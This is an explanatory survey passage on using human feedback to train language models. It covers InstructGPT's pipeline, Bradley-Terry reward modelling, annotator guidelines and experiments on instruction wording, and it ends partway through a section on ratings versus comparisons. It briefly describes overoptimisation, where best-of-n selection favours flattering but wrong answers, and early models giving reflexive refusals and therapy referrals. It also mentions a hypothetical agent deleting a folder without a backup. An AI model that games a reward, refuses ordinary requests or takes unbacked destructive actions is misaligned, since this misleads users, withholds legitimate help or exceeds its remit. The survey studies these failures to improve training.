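# Designing human feedback for language models and measuring its effects

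## How human judgements are used to train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but a likely continuation is often a poor answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training that model further, outputs Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

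Developers call this further training post-training, and human judgements have been a main part of it since 2022. People write answers for the model to imitate, compare or score the answers it produces, correct them, or write the criteria for scoring them. These people are called annotators, and most are paid contractors who follow written guidelines. Their judgements are a proxy for whether an answer is good for the person who asked, which is harder to record. Most of the difficulties with human feedback come from differences between the two.

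### One prompt, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is one sentence: six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water to stop the cooking. Answer B is longer and friendlier. It praises the question, explains how to lower the egg in with a spoon and suggests buttered toast, but it recommends boiling the egg for ten minutes, which gives a hard yolk.

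To give a demonstration, an annotator writes a new answer for the model to imitate, perhaps A with a remark about larger eggs. To give a rating, the annotator scores each answer on a fixed scale, such as 6 for A and 2 for B on a scale of 1 to 7. A comparison records only that A is better than B. A ranking puts more than two answers in order. If answer C says "a few minutes" and answer D gives six minutes but leaves out the cold water, the order might be A, D, C, B. That ranking contains six comparisons, since four answers form six pairs.

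A comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers had recommended ten minutes, the annotator would still have picked one, and the record would look the same.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

The standard way of using such judgements to improve a model comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3, its large model at the time, to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who supplied the judgements. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the rest.

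| Stage | What the annotators supplied | Training prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | About 13,000 | A model that answers instructions |
| Reward modelling | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | 33,000 | A model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new | 31,000 | InstructGPT |

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on demonstrations. The model learns from them what an answer looks like, but it can't learn that one acceptable answer is better than another, or that a plausible answer is bad.

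The second stage trains a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Ranking produces training data for this model quickly, because an annotator who orders nine answers produces 36 comparisons. But those comparisons overlap heavily. When the OpenAI team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training step prevented this overfitting.

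In the third stage, the fine-tuned model writes answers to newly sampled prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although no human checks the answers in this last stage. The reward model learned from answers roughly like those the fine-tuned model writes, and its scores are less trustworthy for very different text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the answers become less probable under the original fine-tuned model. They also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and that mixing some pretraining text back into the training greatly reduced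 this effect.

Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT's answer in 85% of comparisons (±3 percentage points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

Two checks make this more convincing. The test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT models, which might have favoured those models, but results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Annotators who had not produced any of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, the win rate measures the same kind of judgement that was used in training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, and described their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular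 group, mostly their annotators and researchers. InstructGPT also did better on a narrower measure. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward model has to produce a number for each answer, yet annotators only say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives every answer a positive strength, and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, a little algebra turns this into

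P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is 1 higher, 88% if it is 2 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of -1 and -2, and a reward score on its own doesn't measure quality. The OpenAI team set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

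Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.13, and the training step pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and the step pushes the scores towards each other much more strongly.

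The formula is convenient but makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that score differences add up, so if A leads D by 1 and D leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2, whatever annotators think of that pair. Annotators might prefer A to D for its detail, D to C for its precision and C to A for its brevity, but no set of scores can represent such a cycle. The reward model also ends up with the same gap of 1 whether all annotators waver, choosing one answer 73% of the time, or 73% of them are sure of that answer and 27% are sure of the other.

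### Putting the scores to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 4 and scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first answer. Each answer shown requires n times the computing. To avoid repeating this work for every answer, developers can fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt as the usual range for this method.

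Best-of-n can also magnify a small fault in a reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores answers like B, with their friendly padding and hard yolk, above all others, and the language model writes such an answer one time in ten, a user who gets a single unselected answer is misled 10% of the time. With best-of-16, the user is misled 81% of the time, because the reward model selects such an answer whenever at least one of the sixteen is of this kind. This is a simple case of overoptimisation, in which the reward score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

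Reinforcement learning applies a similar pressure during training by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and shifting the model towards those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the probabilities the model gave them before this training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better, and that DPO remains popular because it is much easier to run.

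### Where people come in now

Every reward in InstructGPT's training derived from a person's ranking. By 2026, human feedback was one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with faulty rewards, lists it alongside automatic checks and rubrics. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution. For open-ended requests, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria. An AI judge (a language model standing in for the human annotator) checks the criteria one at a time and combines the results into a score. A rubric for the egg question might award five points for a time of about six minutes and two for the cold water, and subtract one for padding. Developers who use automatic checks may also want to reward style or length, and people still have to decide by how much.

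The public recipe for Tülu 3, from 2024, shows how far training can shift from human judgements to model-generated data and automatic checks. It used around a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other language models, then about a million comparisons built largely from AI feedback, and finally reinforcement learning with automatic checks on some 10,000 prompts. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, used problems with checkable answers, and reward models for general preferences were added at the end.

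Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI data. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He thinks language models now write most demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems. It is less clear whether AI can replace people in making comparisons. Academic experiments find that AI feedback does about as well, but leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. People also write prompts and difficult tasks, establish the correct answers for tests, and set principles for AI judges to apply. A human judgement about one such principle can affect a very large number of comparisons that no human reads.

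According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" and says that paid workers help through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but gives no amounts. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists feedback that users send with the thumbs buttons, without saying how much it contributes. It is not clear that disclosure is improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the most opaque subjects, though that edition also changed some indicators and added companies. Published experiments on feedback therefore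 rely heavily on older or openly documented models, and how well their results apply to the leading models is partly guesswork.

### Reliability and validity

A human judgement can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems need different remedies. Reliability is how consistently the same annotator, or different annotators, reach the same judgement. Validity is how well the judgement measures what it is meant to measure, which for the egg question is whether the user ends up with a runny yolk.

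Suppose each annotator, working independently, has a 70% chance of preferring the correct answer, A, to B. Two annotators will then agree 58% of the time. If a majority vote among nine annotators replaces each single judgement, two such panels will agree 82% of the time, and each will pick A 90% of the time. Now suppose B's friendly tone gives each annotator a 70% chance of preferring B instead. Panels still agree more often than single annotators (82% against 58%), but they also pick the wrong answer more often (90% against 70%).

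Changing the guidelines can have the same effect. Telling annotators always to prefer the longer answer would bring agreement close to 100%, but their judgements would measure only length. A change can also lower agreement while making judgements more accurate. If nine in ten annotators choose B at a glance, two of them agree 82% of the time. If they have to look up the cooking time first, perhaps six in ten choose A, the correct answer. Agreement falls to 52%, which looks like a failure of quality control, but the share of correct judgements has risen from 10% to 60%.

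InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such varied tasks, but noted that the annotators had not written the prompts and could misjudge what a customer wanted. High agreement does not rule out this problem, because several people can misread a request in the same way.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI judges is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. AI judgements therefore tend to be more reliable, and human judgements, with enough filtering, more valid. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measured result. "Low bias" is also relative, since human annotators are prone to favouring long answers and flattery, both of which Lambert lists as faults to watch for in preference data.

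## Writing the instructions annotators follow

An annotator comparing two answers needs to know whether "better" means the one they like more, the one the company would choose, or the one most likely to be true. Guideline writers often use words such as "helpful" and "harmless" without specifying which of these they mean. Each annotator then chooses a meaning, and the resulting label doesn't record which one they chose.

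### Whose judgement counts

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) describes three roles annotators can play. In one, which he calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Annotators try to predict what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike.

In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is right, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers lose this information if they ignore the annotators' labels.

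In the authority role, annotators decide the matter, a little like a legislature, and the designers have reason to accept the decision even if they think it is mistaken. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor can have this authority. He thinks a group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to let it decide.

The roles need different guidelines. The questions in the table are adapted from Coyne's samples, and the third column gives what an annotator would need to answer them.

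| Role | A question that fits it | What the guidelines need | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | The policy, worked cases, and a way to ask the designers | Someone misread the policy, or it has a gap |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this answer true? | How to check, and what to do when unsure | At least one annotator is wrong |
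| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Which community, and a reminder to report its views | The community may be divided |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | What will follow from the decision, with little steering | The public disagrees, and a voting rule has to settle it |

Coyne would choose the annotators' role to suit the question. Extension fits questions about a chatbot's tone, because tone is largely the company's own business. Questions about medicine doses call for evidence from people who know about doses. Coyne would use authority to settle whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election has a true winner, but declining to name him is a political choice, and Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in it.

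Because one product raises all these questions, Coyne advises developers to split "better" into separate qualities, each with its own instructions and annotators. He concedes that someone must then decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward, but replies that a single overall verdict contains the same weighting in hidden form. This seems right, but it doesn't help developers choose the weights, which is the hardest decision.

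Some of the roles given to annotators conflict. A company that recruits annotators to represent the public undermines that purpose if it drops those who disagree with its researchers. The extension and evidence roles also conflict, unless the designers want annotators' judgments to track the facts. The authority role is the most speculative of the three, since Coyne's two clear examples are research proposals for weighting different groups of annotators, not guidelines from a company that had given up its veto.

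In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research, since it collects and combines people's judgements, and content moderation, since it determines what a product may output. They find current practice poor by the standards of survey research, because developers don't establish that a question measures the quality it names or define the population their annotators are supposed to represent. As content moderation, RLHF encodes its rules in a trained model, where outsiders can hardly examine them. After reading OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, they conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to check whose values a deployed model reflects.

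Survey designers try to write guidelines that don't hint at the answer, while moderators write them to fix the answer in advance. A company may have good reasons to instruct its annotators in detail, but it shouldn't then describe the result as what people prefer.

### Guidelines that companies have used

InstructGPT is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension, in which annotators apply the developers' own judgments about what a model should say. Coyne notes that the developers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They asked annotators for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, aims that conflict whenever a user wants something dangerous or false.

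When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, because any other order would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse. They reversed this order for the final evaluations because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They reported that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, which is roughly what its training data had rewarded. When training and evaluation priorities differ like this, a developer can't tell from a poor harmlessness score whether the model failed to learn from the feedback or learned from it well.

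As an exception, the evaluation guidelines allowed annotators to choose an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, they were to imagine which answer they would want from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

Coyne uses InstructGPT to illustrate what he calls fragmentation. An annotator who reads "helpful, truthful, and harmless" might apply company policy, personal conviction or community standards, and the reward model then learns from a mix of all three. He conjectures that this may partly explain why annotators in published studies often agree so little. The example is slightly unfair to InstructGPT, whose guidelines went on to define each word and give examples. But a definition of "harmless" doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use in cases it doesn't cover.

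Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They didn't filter annotators by how well their choices agreed, and hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies this as evidence, but it could equally be a decision to postpone defining the two words, because the team's stated aim was to test training methods.

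Many of the earlier models trained by Bai and colleagues gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The annotation guidelines were loose, but the team attributed the problem to training too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and to having few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Better definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness might also have helped, but they would not have supplied the examples annotators never saw.

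Some later guidelines separate helpfulness from safety completely. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, had annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering harm. An answer that lacks depth and detail scores 0 even if it raises a sensible safety concern. Annotators don't have to weigh helpfulness against safety, but the helpfulness score is dangerous to use alone because detailed help with a crime would score well.

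DeepMind divided harm into specific rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. Annotators judged whether an answer broke a particular rule, such as one against threatening statements or one against financial advice. Coyne classes this as evidence because annotators detect whether a violation occurred, but DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, so extension fits at least as well. People can answer a narrow question more consistently than a broad one. However, an answer can follow every rule and still be useless. DeepMind also collected ordinary comparisons of answers.

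Instructions can also use pairs of examples to show the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The magazine *Inc.* uncovered July 2024 safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers. Under the guidelines, as Futurism describes them, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but may explain in general terms how people avoid security and look for unlocked entrances. (Surge says the document was old and purely for internal research.) Annotators can learn more from this pair than from a ban on anything illegal, but they must still work out whether detail or purpose made the difference when they meet a third request, such as one from a novelist who wants to write a convincing burglary.

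The most recent example is OpenAI's Project Lily. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, the journalist Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. According to *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian account of the leak, a contractor first writes one sentence on what the user wants, then compares four answers and marks at least three points that fit or break the expected behaviour. The contractor also scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

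Ouyang and colleagues noticed that annotators can misjudge what a user wanted. Writing down the user's aim can't prevent this mistake, but it is a sensible response because it leaves a record that a colleague can check.

Much of the rest of the instructions concerns house style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists flattery, emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak" among the faults that contractors look for. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to...". Contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so a score of 7 doesn't mean that an answer is true, and anyone who later uses these scores to measure overall quality will be misled.

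International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports one contractor's complaint that the guidelines changed frequently and sometimes contradicted each other. This is one person's account, but such changes could damage the data. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the warmer of two answers under June's guidelines, and 10% prefer it under July's. If a developer pools equal numbers of labels from both months, the result is an even split, and the reward model learns that warmth makes no difference, even though the annotators followed their instructions well in both months. Storing the guideline version with each label would let the developer separate the two sets and drop or redo the older one.

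### Experiments that varied the instructions

These examples show what companies asked for, but not how much the wording mattered. To find that out, researchers have to give different instructions to similar people and compare the results.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions prescriptive if they ask annotators to apply one written standard, and descriptive if they ask for the annotators' own views. In their hate speech experiment, 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

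The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two of its members agreed on 73.9% of posts. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its members agreed on 93.7%. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group with only a short definition and agreed on 72.5%, no better than the descriptive group. These percentages understate the gap because one label was much more common than the other, so the two groups without full guidelines would have agreed on about two-thirds of posts by chance alone.

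The control group was asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition, and this achieved nothing. Annotators get about as little guidance when a developer asks them to pick the "more harmless" answer, though the result may not carry over, because labelling a short post as hateful or not is simpler than comparing two long answers. The 93.7% agreement also shows reliability, not validity, and Röttger and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They think both approaches are legitimate, and object mainly to datasets whose creators never chose between them. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, but Röttger and colleagues warn that even long guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

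Long guidelines usually contain examples, and annotators tend to repeat the wording of those examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 test sets for language models, mostly made of questions that paid workers had written after reading a few examples. In the average set, 72.7% of the examples shared one pattern of words, and so did 60.5% of the workers' questions. For a test of knowledge about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although they could have used "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" instead.

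To check whether the workers would have written such questions anyway, Parmar and colleagues repeated the collection for two of the test sets without any samples, and the favoured pattern became much rarer. Adding more samples doesn't seem to fix the problem, since workers exaggerated the pattern in several test sets that had used a relatively large number of samples.

The copying also affected what models learned. The team trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and didn't. On the six test sets where they tried two sizes of model, the smaller model averaged 52.6 points out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 44.0 on the others. The larger one averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger one's narrower gap suggests that the effect would be weaker in today's models.

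This result applies most directly to demonstrations, where annotators also write text. The study didn't test whether people who compare answers pick up surface patterns in the same way. The proposed remedy is easy to apply in either case. A developer can keep a large, varied pool of examples, show each annotator a different random handful, and watch the incoming work for phrases that recur too often.

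Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, varied how annotators were trained and what question they were asked. They used a driving game on a grid, not a language model. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Annotators watched pairs of short routes and chose between them. The study tested whether annotators could be made to judge by the points scored during the route, or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. The two can differ, as when someone wins the lottery even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

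In one experiment with ten people in each condition, researchers taught people to calculate either a measure based on points or one based on decisions, with practice and corrections. Both kinds of training brought judgements closer to the intended measure than those of an untrained group. When people trained on a driving game and then moved to a space game with different scoring, training on points still worked but training on decisions didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained on decisions reported more trouble concentrating.

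Another experiment asked a different question in each condition, with nine people per condition. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved judgements slightly towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points scored and where the vehicle ended up, but the question significantly shifted judgements towards the quality of the decisions instead.

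The groups were very small, and the significance tests compared individual judgements, though each person gave dozens. Judgements from one person tend to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the tests imply. In most conditions, better compliance came with labels that produced a more accurate reward function. But training people to judge by points in the driving game produced a worse one, even though they had learned to follow the instructions.

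Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most feedback for language models concerns a single answer, where these measures are largely the same. They differ more when a model works through a long task. For example, an AI agent might delete a folder without making a backup, and the folder might turn out to be worthless. An annotator may forgive the deletion if asked which attempt went better, but probably won't if asked which attempt showed better judgement. The team expects its methods to be most useful for language models on such tasks, but hasn't tried them there.

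Annotators' beliefs about the purpose of their labels may also affect how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Treiman and colleagues, in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. This is relevant to the questions Coyne recommends for the authority role, because they mention what the system should be able to do. Coyne, writing in 2026, lists the effect of instructions on annotators as a question that still needs experiments.

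### How much room principles leave

Another approach is to start from finished labels and ask how far a given set of principles could have determined them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of discretion from law, where judges decide cases that the rules don't settle. They apply it to the harmlessness comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022 and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset of safety comparisons.

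Their method takes a list of principles and asks, for each principle separately, which of two answers follows it better. "Neither" is a permitted reply. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. The annotator has nothing to decide.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer. For someone in pain, "take an aspirin" might do better on being helpful and "see a doctor" on referring people to experts.
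- Indifference: no principle favours either answer, and the annotator is on their own.

Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project that gathered chatbot rules from the public, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply them one at a time. The principles conflicted on between 15% and 20% of answer pairs. Where the principles agreed on an answer, the human annotators had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data, and in 14.4% of cases in the PKU data when choosing the better answer overall. The researchers call these choices arbitrary.

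The annotators hadn't received these 21 principles, so it is too strong to say they disobeyed them. A consensus may also rest on a single principle, with the other 20 favoring neither answer. And GPT-4o makes mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. When they had other models choose between the answers in the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, as expected when a model is compared with its own judgments. Some of the annotators' 28.9% therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o judges. It is safer to treat that figure as the gap between what the annotators valued and what this particular list, as GPT-4o applies it, would have required.

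When principles conflict, annotators' choices show which ones they favour. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" support different answers in 50 pairs, and annotators side with "avoid harm" in 40, a win rate of 80%. Buyl and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn such win rates into a score for each principle. If these were the only two principles compared, "avoid harm" would score 1.39 higher than "be helpful".

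In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty scored highest, while "be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" scored near the bottom. This unwritten order of priorities makes sense for data about harmlessness but would be a poor one for a general assistant.

The researchers also compared how people and models ranked the principles, by measuring the share of pairs of principles that the two put in opposite order. The two reward models they trained on the Anthropic data differed from the human annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs. They then used these reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning, and had the language models choose between answers before and after this training. The language models differed from the annotators on 69% and 39% of pairs before training, and on 71% and 44% after it. Reinforcement learning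 barely changed how these models judge other answers, and the test doesn't show whether it changed the answers they write.

A team can sort a pilot batch in the same way before paying for thousands of labels. If two principles often conflict, the instructions need a rule about which takes priority. If the principles often favor neither response, the team may need another principle, or may prefer to let annotators declare a tie. Choices that go against a consensus among the principles are worth discussing with the annotators who made them, because they may have noticed something that the writers of the instructions missed.

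The analysis would be easier if annotators recorded their reasons, because researchers would not need to use GPT-4o to infer them afterwards. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing each label with the guidelines the annotator relied on, information that most projects lose.

### Repairing a vague instruction

A 2024 OpenAI paper studied rule-based rewards, a method in which an AI judge checks answers against written rules. In one of its experiments, annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries. The researchers argued that without precise instructions, annotators fall back on their own assumptions, which can make the model overcautious or judgemental. Fixing this often means collecting the labels again, which is slow and expensive.

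A hypothetical example shows how an instruction might be revised. Suppose the whole instruction is "Choose the more helpful answer, and avoid harm." A user says they took ibuprofen two hours ago, still have back pain, and asks whether they can also take paracetamol. Answer A explains that most adults can take both, lists the main exceptions, and reminds the user to stay within the dose on each packet and check that none of their other medicines contains paracetamol. Answer B declines to give medical advice and suggests asking a pharmacist.

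Mara chooses A, because it answers the question and she can see nothing dangerous in it. Tom chooses B. He takes "avoid harm" to mean that a chatbot should stay out of medicine, since somewhere a user will have a condition the answer doesn't cover. Neither has been careless. The instruction doesn't define harm or state which aim wins, and a third annotator would only break the tie without settling the question. The designers have to decide, and might write:

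1. Judge harm by what would probably happen if this user followed the answer.
2. General information of the kind printed on a medicine packet is acceptable if it is accurate and mentions the main exceptions. Prefer it to an answer that only refers the user elsewhere.
3. If the user mentions something that makes the general advice unsafe, such as kidney disease or an overdose, prefer the answer that sends them to a professional.
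4. If you can't tell whether the information is accurate, don't guess. Pass the comparison to a reviewer with medical training.

Under the revised instructions, Tom chooses A even if he would have preferred a more cautious policy. Mara would choose B if the user had mentioned kidney disease and A had ignored it. The revision also separates two of the annotator roles Coyne describes. Annotators extend the company's decisions in points 1 to 3 to new cases, while point 4 requires evidence from someone who knows the subject.

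The revised instruction also affects the reward model. Suppose 60% of annotators chose A under the old instruction and 95% choose it under the new one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward exceeds B's by only 0.41 in the first case and by 2.94 in the second. If the designers had chosen Tom's reading instead, B would have gained a similar lead, and the model would have learned just as strongly to send people with sore backs to the pharmacist.

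The designers should test the new wording on fresh cases, including some outside medicine, before they adopt it. If every example in the guidelines involves a painkiller, annotators may learn to favor detailed answers about medicine but still disagree about answers on tenancy law and electrical wiring.

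## Choosing between comparisons and ratings

Even with clear guidelines, designers must decide what annotators should record. Suppose Mara and Tom, now following the revised instructions about painkillers, both think answer A is better than answer B. On a scale of 1 to 7, Mara would give A a 6 and B a 5, while Tom, who is harder to please, would give them a 4 and a 3. If the software sends A to Tom and B to Mara, A gets a 4 and B gets a 5, so the answer they both consider worse gets the higher rating, even though neither made a mistake.

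A comparison avoids this because one person judges both answers at once. It is also less affected by drift in an annotator's standards. After a run of excellent answers, Tom may give a 3 to something he would have given a 4 an hour earlier, but in a comparison he will be stricter with both answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, name inconsistency between annotators, and within one annotator, as difficulties with rating scales. Developers can subtract each annotator's average from that annotator's ratings, but this only works if everyone judges a similar mix of answers.

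Comparisons don't measure absolute quality, and they don't show how answers to different prompts compare. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to reject every answer below some standard.

According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons or rankings and keep any ratings as extra information. In many comparisons, raters also mark how much better the chosen answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers have often discarded the strength of the preference before training and kept only which answer was chosen.

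### Learning from scores and from choices

The usual way to learn from ratings is regression. The reward model predicts a score s for an answer that an annotator rated y, and training reduces the squared error:

loss = (s - y)²

If the rating is 4 and the model predicts 5.5, the squared-error loss is 2.25. Regression treats the steps from 2 to 3 and from 6 to 7 as equal, but annotators may not see them that way. If two annotators rate an answer 7 and two rate it 1, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 4, which none of them gave.

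For comparisons, let g be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)), the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The ordinary loss uses only g. Two variants add m, the strength of the preference, which here is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- Plain: -ln σ(g)
- With a margin: -ln σ(g - m)
- Scaled: -m ln σ(g)

Meta used the margin version for its Llama 2 models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study by Nvidia, introduced the scaled version. The losses below also come from that study.

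| Score gap g | Stated strength m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| -1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| -3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin can produce a large loss on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. When an annotator calls an answer much better and the model puts it ahead by only 1, the loss is 2.13, the same as for getting a slight preference the wrong way round. The margin also requires the developer to decide how much reward "much better" is worth, here about three points. Scaling the loss doesn't require a target gap in reward. It has the same effect as putting a strong comparison into the data three times, so it gives the most weight to the mistakes that annotators thought were serious.

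### How often the two forms disagree

The best-known experiment on choosing between comparisons and ratings is in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). The researchers used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' labels for each item and turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer had scored higher. The ratings and the direct comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

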